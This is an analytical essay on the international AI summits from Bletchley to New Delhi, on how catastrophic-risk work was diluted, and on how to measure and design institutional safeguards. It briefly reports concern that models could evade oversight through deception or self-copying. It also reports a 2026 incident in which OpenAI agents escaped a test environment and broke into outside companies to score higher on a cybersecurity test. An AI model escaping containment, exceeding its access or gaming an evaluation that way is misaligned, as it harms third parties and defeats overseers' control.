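# Institutional safeguards that keep catastrophic risk on broad AI agendas

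## How catastrophic risk entered the international AI agenda and how the agenda widened

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four international summits on artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. The first dealt mainly with the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. By the fourth, skills, access to computing, energy, science and economic growth took up most of the programme, and the closing declaration did not contain the word "risk". The series has no charter or permanent secretariat. Each host chooses the theme and the guest list and leads the drafting of a legally non-binding closing text, so the agenda can change with the host.

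Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, comparable damage or a lasting loss of human control. It can come from misuse, for instance if someone uses a model to develop a biological weapon or attack the computers that run a power grid. It can also come from the system's own behaviour, if a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. The concern is mostly with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task, rather than systems with a single job such as reading X-rays. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026.

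Dilution is a decline in an institution's attention, resources or obligations on catastrophic risk as its agenda widens. A forum can add employment and economic growth to its agenda without dilution if it still does at least as much about catastrophic risk. A safeguard is an institutional device meant to prevent dilution, such as a separate track, a dedicated report or a legal duty.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

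Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, convened the first meeting under the name AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its stated purpose was narrow, with four of the five objectives in the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) concerning safety at the frontier: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for international collaboration, measures for individual organisations to take, and joint research, including on how to evaluate models. The fifth was to show how safe development would let AI do good around the world. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part, though later accounts often give the number as 100.

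All twenty-eight countries at the AI Safety Summit, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. New Zealand joined a year later. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories named intentional misuse and unintended problems of control as routes to catastrophe. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In response, they made modest promises to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop their own national policies to deal with them.

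The more practical results came from side agreements. Governments backed a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. Several governments and the leading developers agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release, and the UK launched the first AI Safety Institute to do such testing. Seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had published their safety policies a few days earlier. Participants also discussed stronger measures, such as turning voluntary commitments into law and presuming a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, but left them for later summits.

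There was already pressure to widen the agenda. The declaration opens with housing, employment, education, health and the UN's development goals, and discusses frontier AI only from its fourth paragraph. According to the UK government, participants disagreed about which risks to prioritise, and many wanted bias, disinformation and inequality tackled as urgently as frontier risks. The UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners used the occasion to announce an £80 million programme on AI for development in Africa.

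### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. China Daily reported that it was a smaller event, with a virtual session for leaders on the first day and an in-person meeting of ministers on the second. The hosts' goals were now safety, innovation and inclusivity. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which treats these goals as interrelated.

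The governments were, however, more specific about catastrophic risk than they had been at Bletchley. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement, which appears with the leaders' texts in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, whether by deceiving people or by copying and adapting itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds, meaning levels of capability or risk at which someone must act, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. The leaders also declared that they intended to build an international network for the science of AI safety.

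Sixteen companies from the US, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the same summit. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the French meeting if they had not already done so. A safety framework is a developer's policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models.

China took part in person but did not sign the ministerial statement, The Independent reported. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, mentions China's part in the discussions but does not explain why it did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had been at Bletchley, are also missing from the list of countries, while Mexico and New Zealand are on it. Seoul therefore combined a wider agenda with firmer plans on catastrophic risk, but lost the signature of one of the two leading AI powers.

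### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and co-chaired it with India. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) listed three objectives: giving many users access to independent, safe and reliable AI, reducing AI's environmental footprint, and making global governance effective and inclusive. The five themes for discussion were public-service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries attended, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

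The closing statement, as published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists six priorities, including closing digital divides, the labour market and the environment. In a single short paragraph on safety, the signatories praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. The statement does not mention weapons, loss of control, or the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for by this date. This is the first clear case of dilution in the series, since a specific piece of planned work on catastrophic risk dropped out of the joint text just as the agenda expanded.

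The Canadian list has 58 countries, including China and India, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. According to CSIS, the United States objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the language on inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that policies for growth should come before safety. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says that several other countries from the Bletchley process refused. He does not name them, but Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye were at Bletchley and are missing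 from the Canadian list.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 20 February 2026, the first of the series in a developing country. IndiaAI's *About the Summit* presents it as a move from political statements to measurable results and as a way to amplify the voice of the Global South. Safe and trusted AI was one of the summit's seven "chakras", or areas of cooperation. The other six were human capital, social inclusion, resilience and efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth.

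This was also the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 recorded participants, while Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports 300,000. More than 100 countries sent representatives, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet came. According to an attendee cited in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year, so few Chinese participants came.

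Endorsements of the New Delhi declaration rose after its release. AFP reported 86 countries and two international organisations on the day of release (Malay Mail, 2026). The list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names, and Vikaspedia, drawing on an Indian government release, gives 91. The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration. Of the countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the embassy's list, and either may have endorsed it later.

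The signatories endorsed a set of aspirations, most of them attached to a voluntary initiative that they "take note" of. The organisers' heading "Safe and Trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI" in the declaration. Under that heading, the signatories recognised industry-led voluntary measures and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons. The text does not mention frontier models, weapons or loss of control, and it contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety", as CEPA, another Washington think tank, pointed out.

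The United States endorsed the India summit's declaration a year after its refusal in Paris. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), the head of the US delegation welcomed the shift from "safety" to "action" to "impact" and repeated that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI. That position is consistent with signing a declaration that imposes no obligations. Brookings may be right that the signature shows a possible openness to voluntary cooperation, but it is poor evidence of agreement about catastrophic risk, which the declaration does not mention. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028.

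### Why the hosts widened the agenda

The choice of participants explains much of why the agenda widened. Very few countries can build frontier models, and most governments invited to Paris and Delhi had more immediate worries than catastrophic risk, above all whether their people would get access to the technology. A host who wants a hundred countries to attend has to offer them something, and a text they can all accept will tend to avoid the issues that divide them.

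India also made the development case out of conviction. Its organisers argued that computing power and AI capability are concentrated in a few states and companies, and that developing countries could use AI to skip stages of development if they had access to it. Some people who work on AI safety accept part of this criticism. In an interview for Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a governance group, called the field's failure to bring in the Global South a flaw. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) defends India's emphasis on health, farming and education as a useful corrective to a debate preoccupied with existential risk and corporate competition.

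Industrial promotion is a less principled reason for the wider agenda, and the hosts were open about it. France announced €109 billion of investment during its summit. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers in Delhi, told Transformer that one of the three main goals was to present India as the AI service provider for the whole world. Fortune (2026) judged the week in Delhi strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments. It is awkward to discuss whether the next model might be too dangerous to release in front of investors and ministers who have come to announce data centres.

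Some hosts had also come to think the early fears were overdone. In Paris, according to RUSI, delegates heard from the opening address onwards that existential risk was science fiction. Singh said, more mildly, that the risks remained but that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". That is true, but the Bletchley warning was about models more capable than those of 2023, so two years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the next generation. As Transformer noted, Anthropic and OpenAI had both said, in the week before Singh's remarks appeared, that they were no longer able to exclude serious dangers from their newest models.

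The Seoul Declaration of May 2024 already refers to the coming "AI Action Summit", so France had chosen the new theme for the Paris summit well before the American election. The Trump administration, which took office three weeks before the summit, sped up a shift that France had begun for its own reasons. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that the administration had stipulated that the Paris statement should not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations.

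Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, worried before the Delhi summit that "this broadening leads to a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". The record up to that point supports his concern. It is less clear that the newer subjects benefited from this dilution. DFRLab found no concrete mechanism in the Delhi declaration to address bias, misuse of surveillance or the displacement of workers, and Alanoca and Okolo describe civil society groups being shut out of the main discussions.

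### Six devices

Governments, companies and campaigners have tried or proposed six main devices for keeping catastrophic risk on the agenda.

- A dedicated scientific report, now the International AI Safety Report, brings together the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it could cause serious harm.
- A standing UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is meant to supply evidence on the risks, opportunities and social effects of AI.
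- Government testing institutes examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities, before release where the developer gives them access.
- Commitments addressed only to frontier developers ask those companies to publish a safety framework and keep to it.
- Red lines prohibit particular uses or behaviours of AI whatever their benefits.
- A separate safety track in law gives the developers of the most capable models legal duties of their own, apart from the rules for other AI.

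Three of these safeguards go back to the first two summits. Bletchley led to the scientific report and the first testing institute, and Seoul added the plan for a network of institutes and the company commitments. General Assembly resolution 79/325 created the UN panel. Legal duties and proof of safety before release came up at Bletchley only as ideas for later. The thresholds discussed in Seoul would have triggered precautions, which are weaker than a prohibition.

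The three older safeguards all remained after the agenda shifted. According to CSIS, many of the companies that signed in Seoul had complied by the Paris summit. Bengio presented a new edition of the report in Delhi. The British and American institutes also continued their work, though by then both governments had dropped "safety" from the institutes' names.

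## How to measure whether a safeguard works

The designer of a safeguard should first write down, in one sentence, what the safeguard has to protect. An institution can devote attention, expertise or money to catastrophic risk, or create obligations to address it, and a safeguard that protects one of these may fail to protect another. A yearly scientific report supplies expertise but obliges no government to act on it. A testing institute can keep its budget even after ministers stop reading its findings.

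No evidence could contradict the statement "AI safety will remain a priority," so it can't be used to measure whether a safeguard works. A better statement might be: "Until 2029, the institute will employ at least 40 people full time to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities." An outsider can check this, and it covers expertise and, through the salaries, some money. But it doesn't cover obligations, so the institute could meet its target even if every developer ignored the results.

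### Four ways an institution changes

Institutions seldom openly decide to drop a subject. The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen begin *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* with the example of the British House of Lords. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish it, but no Labour government ever did. Governments of three different parties cut its powers in 1911, added life peers in 1958 and sharply reduced the number of hereditary peers in 1999. Although no single step transformed the chamber, an assembly of aristocrats became a defender of civil liberties. Mahoney and Thelen sort such changes into four forms.

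- Displacement means that new rules replace the old ones. The Bletchley Declaration set an "agenda for addressing frontier AI risk", and the Paris statement put six broader priorities in its place.
- Layering means that new rules join the old ones, which stay in force. European conservatives who could not dismantle public pensions added voluntary private ones alongside them. In Seoul, the hosts added innovation and inclusivity to safety.
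- Drift means that the rules stand still while the world moves, so their effect changes. Japan's ruling party kept its majority partly by not redrawing electoral districts as voters moved to the cities. A developer's testing rules drift if they still describe a chatbot after the company has begun to sell agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.
- Conversion means that people keep the rules but turn them to another purpose, as the YMCA moved from a religious mission to community work. A government testing institute would undergo conversion if its staff stopped looking for dangerous capabilities and began to help companies sell abroad.

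According to Mahoney and Thelen, how an institution is likely to change depends on whether defenders of the existing rules can block change, and on how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing those rules. If defenders can block change and the rules leave little discretion, layering is likely, because opponents can add new rules but cannot remove the existing ones. If the rules leave more discretion, drift is more likely. If defenders are weak, opponents can replace strict rules (displacement) or turn loose ones to new purposes (conversion).

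Nobody in the AI summit series can veto a host's choice of theme, and no charter limits it. The scheme therefore predicts conversion, which fits the record. The series continued under the successive names of Safety, Action and Impact, but each host replaced the previous agenda and gave the series a new purpose. A precise legal duty that opponents lack the votes to repeal would probably erode through added exemptions instead.

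Each form of institutional change calls for a different check. Displacement shows up when the evaluator compares the earlier and later texts of the rules. Layering lowers the share of the agenda that goes to catastrophic risk, so the evaluator has to measure that share as well as the amount of work, which may stay the same. Drift leaves texts, budgets and staff lists unchanged, so the evaluator has to compare the rules with what current models can do. Conversion can leave the budget unchanged and shows up only in how the staff spend their time.

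Institutional change can also work in favour of a cause. The US Congress deliberately created a weak Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964. Officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law broadly enough to produce one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. An evaluator who read only the statute would have missed this change.

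### Counting headings and words

Two quick ways to measure a meeting's attention to safety are to count how many of its headings concern safety and how often the words "risk" and "safety" occur in its closing text. The table gives both measures for the four summits, but only the share of headings for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva in July 2026.

The Bletchley figure counts the declaration's agenda on frontier risk as the only heading. The Seoul headings come from the ministers' statement. The Paris headings are the five discussion themes, one of which appears as "trust, safety and security" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The Delhi headings come from the declaration as India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published it, with 92 endorsers. The United Nations (2026) listed the Dialogue's four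 themes as "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", opportunities, digital divides and human rights. The word counts include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", but exclude titles and lists of signatories.

| Meeting | Headings on safety | Share | "Risk" | "Safety" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, 2023 | 1 of 1 | 100% | 18 | 12 |
| Seoul, 2024: leaders | – | – | 4 | 8 |
| Seoul, 2024: ministers | 1 of 3 | 33% | 22 | 20 |
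| Paris, 2025 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 | 4 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 1 of 7 | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| UN Dialogue, 2026 | 1 of 4 | 25% | – | – |

The shares fall at every summit, but they depend on which list the evaluator picks. Using the British government's five stated objectives for Bletchley would give 4 of 5 instead of 1 of 1. Using the Paris statement's six priorities instead of the programme's five themes lowers the share from 20% to 17%. The one priority that counts towards the 17% includes "safe" as one of seven adjectives for AI, alongside "open", "inclusive" and "ethical".

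The Seoul summit shows how badly both measures can mislead. Safety's share of the headings had already dropped by two thirds, yet the summit produced the firmest commitments of the series. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) calls the developers' Frontier AI Safety Commitments its key outcome, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) calls them its most significant result. The word counts depend on which text is counted. In the leaders' declaration, reproduced in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), "risk" occurs 78% less often than at Bletchley. In the ministers' longer statement of the following day, it occurs 22% more often.

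The share of an agenda spent on catastrophic risk can also fall while the time spent on it grows. Suppose a forum holds ten hours of sessions one year, all on catastrophic risk, and forty the next, with twelve on catastrophic risk. The share drops from 100% to 30%, although the time has risen by a fifth. Other topics have been layered on without diluting the original work. Shares are a better measure when the total time is fixed, as with the few hours that heads of government will spend meeting together.

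Headings and word counts are also poor evidence of content. The UN Dialogue scores better than Paris or Delhi, but its safety theme does not mention frontier models or loss of control. The one "risk" in the Paris statement concerns the integrity of information, so a count limited to catastrophic risk would be zero. Delhi's count is zero, but Brookings describes sessions there on testing and evaluation, and work on a second version of the reporting framework through which developers disclose their safety practices under a G7 code of conduct. A host could restore the 2023 count by adding a few sentences to a draft, without anyone doing more about the risk.

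### What to count instead

Named deliverables with follow-up dates are harder to inflate. The ministers' statement at Seoul, published by the Australian government, listed two that were due before the Paris summit: proposals on thresholds for severe risk and the final version of the scientific report. The report has since reached a further edition, but the thresholds disappeared from the joint text. That record is more useful than a fall from 33% to 20% because it shows which deliverable was lost.

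By the same test, the Paris statement treated safety differently from its other subjects. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada announced a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs, but it named no product and set no date for safety.

The Delhi declaration names the Trusted AI Commons as a deliverable, but the Commons is voluntary and has no deadline. The same is true of every other initiative in the declaration, including the charter on access to computing and the principles on reskilling. By this measure, safety did no worse than jobs or growth. Catastrophic risk still fared worse, because the declaration does not direct the Commons towards it.

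The evaluator should count only the staff and money devoted to catastrophic risk, and adjust budgets for inflation. The evaluator should also track workload, because drift can weaken a safeguard even when no one cuts anything. If an institute has 50 testers and examines five models one year and twenty the next, the number of testers per model falls from 10 to 2.5.

For each duty, the evaluator should record who must do what, by when, and who enforces it. Mahoney and Thelen point out that American workplace safety varied widely between presidents under the same law, depending on how vigorously the responsible agency enforced it. The evaluator should therefore count inspections and penalties too. A proposed law should not be counted as a duty until a legislature passes it.

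Bletchley is a poor baseline because a meeting on one subject automatically scores 100%, and any broader successor will look like a decline. It is better to fix the baseline and the definitions before the safeguard takes effect, and to measure against them for several years, since gradual change may not show between one summit and the next. Somebody other than the host should keep the record. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, has promised to track what participants agreed at all four summits and how far they have carried it out.

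### Separating safeguards from events

A good score does not show that the safeguard caused it, because outside shocks can also change institutions. Mahoney and Thelen complain that most scholars explain institutional change by such shocks, and several occurred in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Both dates come from Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

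A week after the second disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers issued a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). In September, heads of the companies called for a slowdown. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes loss of control as a worry that has moved from science fiction to a pressing concern.

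This may not be the result of a safeguard built in 2024, since the people involved mainly cite events. Axios attributes the growing pressure for government intervention to the companies' technical disclosures, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the July intrusion as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Progress in AI may also have contributed. In the employees' statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which would worry people even without an accident.

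*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in late June 2026. The last survey took place eleven weeks after the Mythos disclosure, so general concern had barely moved by then. But a question about daily life may be too broad to pick up fear of catastrophe.

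Polls about extinction show a different trend. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of American adult citizens were very or somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. MarketingProfs reported that the figure among adults was 36% by the end of 2024. A later YouGov poll found that concern rose between March and the summer of 2025, well before the incidents of 2026. Concern had also fallen before the Paris summit, so a change in public mood may have contributed to the narrowing of safety work there.

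Public reaction also differed by political group. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern about extinction rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. If incidents alone had driven the change, we would expect concern to have shifted in both groups. Party politics is probably part of the explanation, since President Trump opposed a slowdown. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed a week of warnings about the technology, reports that worry also grew in Britain.

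The highest figures come from the end of September, when the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Comparing that 73% with YouGov's 36% would exaggerate the rise, because the two pollsters worded their questions differently. Voters can also be concerned about AI without making it a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a June poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

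To separate the effects of different events, pollsters have to ask the same question before and after each one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a useful model. It repeats core questions across two surveys, one that ended on 20 March and another that ran from 16 June to 19 July. The Mythos disclosure fell between them, and the second survey closed two days before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion.

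For institutions, the best evidence comes from decisions made before the incidents. Mythos cannot have influenced an institute's budget for early 2026, and the UN published its four themes for the Global Dialogue on 15 June, five weeks before the July disclosure. The period between the Paris summit and April 2026 is therefore a better test of a safeguard than the months that followed. Political interest was low during that period, and a safeguard that kept its staff, deadlines and duties throughout did what its designers wanted.

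Comparing agencies can help with the later months. Suppose two agencies each have 20 people working on catastrophic risk in March 2026, and only one has a protected budget. By December the protected agency has 26 and the other has 25. Events would explain about five of the protected agency's six new posts, and the safeguard might explain the other. This holds only if the two agencies would otherwise have grown alike, which is doubtful because governments that protect a budget probably cared more about the risk to begin with. The split between liberals and conservatives also shows that the same news can affect groups differently. Minutes and drafts would add firmer evidence if, for instance, they showed that officials used a threshold or a testing agreement that already existed when the news broke.

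Safeguards can also help to produce the incidents that revive concern. OpenAI's agents broke out during a cybersecurity evaluation, a kind of test that the Seoul commitments were meant to encourage. If a company ran such a test, or disclosed the result, because of a commitment, then the commitment deserves some credit for the alarm. The case for giving that credit is weak for the largest developers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, so these companies might well have run the tests anyway. On present evidence, incidents and rapid progress explain more of the revival of concern than any safeguard does.

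### Whether a fall in attention is a mistake

Even an accurate measurement of a fall in attention does not show that the fall was wrong. An article from eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade and development, defends the move away from Bletchley's focus on risk as a rebalancing that brought clarity to the debate. Attention might reasonably fall if the danger had shrunk or a specialised body had taken over work that a summit did badly, but the fall would be a mistake if the danger was growing and nobody else had picked up the work. Judging which is the case requires evidence about the models and other institutions, which counting headings does not provide.

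*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults in which about eight in ten Americans wanted their government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. About as many wanted the same for protecting workers, so public priorities alone are not enough to justify a narrow agenda.

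## Choosing between a separate safety track and integration across the agenda

An institution that widens its agenda can keep catastrophic risk on it in two ways. Ring-fencing gives the issue its own track, body or budget that other issues cannot draw on. Mainstreaming makes it part of every track and body. A summit host could ring-fence the issue by setting up a working group that deals only with catastrophic risk and is guaranteed two hours with ministers. The host could mainstream it by asking the groups on science, energy and access to models to address catastrophic risk in their own work. The access group, for instance, would have to consider whether a model that anyone can download might help somebody make a biological weapon.

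### What each arrangement costs

Ring-fencing makes somebody responsible for the problem, so people know whom to ask if the work isn't done. A separate body can also hire people with rare skills, such as biologists who can judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a pathogen, and keep them on that work when another subject becomes fashionable.

A drawback of a separate track is that its specialists may talk mainly to each other and write good papers that nobody else in the institution reads. Meanwhile, the decisions that raise or lower the risk are made elsewhere, for instance when a finance ministry subsidises data centres. A separate track is also easy to remove, because an opponent has to delete only one line from a budget or programme, although people tend to notice when a whole track disappears.

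Mainstreaming extends safety work to decisions outside a separate safety track. It can also make the subject more legitimate, since officials who work on health or energy may come to see it as part of their own job. But when every department shares a responsibility, each can assume that another is handling it. Success is also hard to check. An outsider can quickly count the staff of a safety unit, but would have to read every department's work to learn whether a paragraph about risk had changed any decision.

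Separate tracks and integration have both been used for longer in other fields than in AI, and the best evidence on integration, or mainstreaming, comes from gender equality and climate policy.

### Gender equality after 1995

At the UN's 1995 conference on women in Beijing, governments adopted mainstreaming as a strategy for gender equality. Many advocates had concluded that separate women's offices and projects were too small and had too little influence over the main budgets. Under the new approach, officials planning a road or an irrigation scheme would consider from the start how it would affect women as well as men.

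Development institutions that tried integrating gender across their work were disappointed by the results. In 2012 the African Development Bank's evaluation department published a synthesis of evaluations that found limited results and blamed the lack of any system to hold people accountable for the work or reward them for doing it. The African Development Bank (2020) cited that finding and the bank's 2014 action plan, which also blamed competing leadership priorities and a shortage of resources. The planners called the outcome "gender policy evaporation" and thought it had affected most, if not all, development organisations.

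The policy was still in force, and the way the bank counted projects helped to hide the problem. The bank could count a project as having mainstreamed gender even if the project's actions were nominal and made no discernible difference to women. An AI forum could make the same mistake by counting a working group as having addressed safety whenever its report contains a sentence on the subject.

In July 2010 the UN General Assembly merged four smaller bodies into UN Women, which had its own head and budget and the task of coordinating the rest of the UN system on gender equality. Other UN agencies kept their duty to mainstream, but after fifteen years of mainstreaming, governments thought the subject still needed a dedicated body as well. The merger does not prove that a dedicated body works better, and the bank's evaluators had no comparison group of lenders that had relied on separate offices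 alone.

### The EU's climate target

The European Union tried to make its climate effort checkable by promising to spend at least 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action, spread across its existing programmes. In 2021 the European Commission reported that it had spent €216 billion, or 20.1%. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) found that the Commission had overstated this total by at least €72 billion and that the true share was around 13%.

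The error came largely from how the Commission counted climate spending. It gave each type of spending a coefficient based on its expected contribution to climate objectives: 100% for a significant contribution, 40% for a moderate one and zero for none. A €10 million project with a moderate contribution would therefore add €4 million to the total.

Farm funding accounted for half of the reported climate spending and over 80% of the overstatement. Farmers can lose part of their EU payments if they break rules on matters such as soil, food safety and animal welfare. The Commission used 20% of one large block of payments to represent this penalty, then applied the 40% coefficient. It therefore counted 8% of the block, or €17.5 billion, as climate spending. The auditors found that real penalties were well below 20%, that many farmers got only a warning and that small farmers faced no penalty.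 They judged the contribution negligible.

A further €16.1 billion went to farmers in areas with natural constraints. These payments do not directly address climate change, and they encourage farmers to keep up production and the emissions that come with it. Emissions from EU farming had not fallen since 2010.

Mainstreaming still delivered the reach that its supporters promise. The auditors described their figures as indicative, but even after the correction about €144 billion went to climate action, probably far more than governments would have put into a separate climate fund. Mainstreaming also made relabelling attractive, because an institution under pressure to reach a target can reclassify old payments more easily than it can change them.

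The overstatement was discovered because the EU had a numerical target, a published method and an independent auditor. Even with all three, the Commission overstated the total by 50%. The EU then raised the target to 30% for 2021–2027, and the auditors found that most of the reporting weaknesses remained.

### The Trust track in Paris

AI summits have not tried mainstreaming in this full sense. The hosts in Paris and Delhi chose separation, at least formally, by giving safety its own track.

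Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, led the Paris track on trust in AI. More than 20 states, the European Commission, about 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies took part in its discussions, according to the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. The track's plans covered AI's effect on cybersecurity, serious risks from malicious use, the manipulation of information, ethics and discrimination. Participants would also review the developers' voluntary safety commitments.

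A month before the Paris summit, its Trust track seemed a reasonable place for the work begun at Bletchley and Seoul. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues described that work as still "a core component" of the programme, but warned that the broader scope could dilute it. They wanted progress reports in Paris on the companies' safety frameworks, Bengio's scientific report and the network of testing institutes.

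According to DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), the organisers then removed the panels on AI safety from the official programme at the last minute and moved a panel on Bengio's report to a side event. The details call for some caution because DGA is a consultancy that advises companies and relied partly on conversations with officials. However, they fit the closing statement, which promised no new product for safety. The episode also shows how easily a host can remove sessions from a safety track when nobody has guaranteed it time on the programme.

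The summit did produce some work on cybersecurity. ANSSI released a paper on building trust in AI through a cyber-risk approach, which 19 partners co-signed. It also ran a half-day exercise in which AI developers and security specialists practised responding to attacks involving AI systems. In a review of the exercise that September, ANSSI cited 57 press articles as a sign of its impact, but press coverage is weak evidence that any system became safer. The work was relevant because cyberattacks are one route to catastrophe, but it was a small part of what ministers in Seoul had planned, and the paper did not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

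Poupard went on to co-chair a French national council, the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, with Anne Bouverot, who had been the president's special envoy for the summit. The summits have no secretariat to inherit the track, and the organisers in Delhi set up a new group with a new chair and new deliverables.

Bengio's report fared better than the safety track. The panel about it lost its slot, but the report came out as planned, and techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* listed its publication among the main results. Governments had commissioned the report at Bletchley, well before the French working groups began to meet in the summer of 2024. This is only one comparison, but the work that survived did not depend on the host's timetable.

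### The Safe and Trusted AI group in Delhi

India chaired all seven Delhi working groups and appointed co-chairs from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, led the group on safe and trusted AI, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs. Only governments and international organisations could join. Ravindran later described the group's work to Nidhi Singh, a researcher at Carnegie India, in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026).

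In the week before the summit, the organisers told Transformer to expect a "global governance framework for AI" as one of the group's two deliverables. The group instead produced a guidance note, which Ravindran stressed was neither a framework nor a policy document. It lists issues that a national AI policy should address and leaves each country to decide how. Ravindran thought that almost none of the countries that supported the note would have backed a prescriptive one.

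At Delhi, safety had become the subject of one voluntary text among several. Twenty-two countries endorsed it, about as many as endorsed each of the others. CPPR's *India AI Summit* lists 22 endorsements for the charter on spreading access to AI, 20 for an alliance on inclusion and 24 for the principles on skills. The main declaration had roughly 90.

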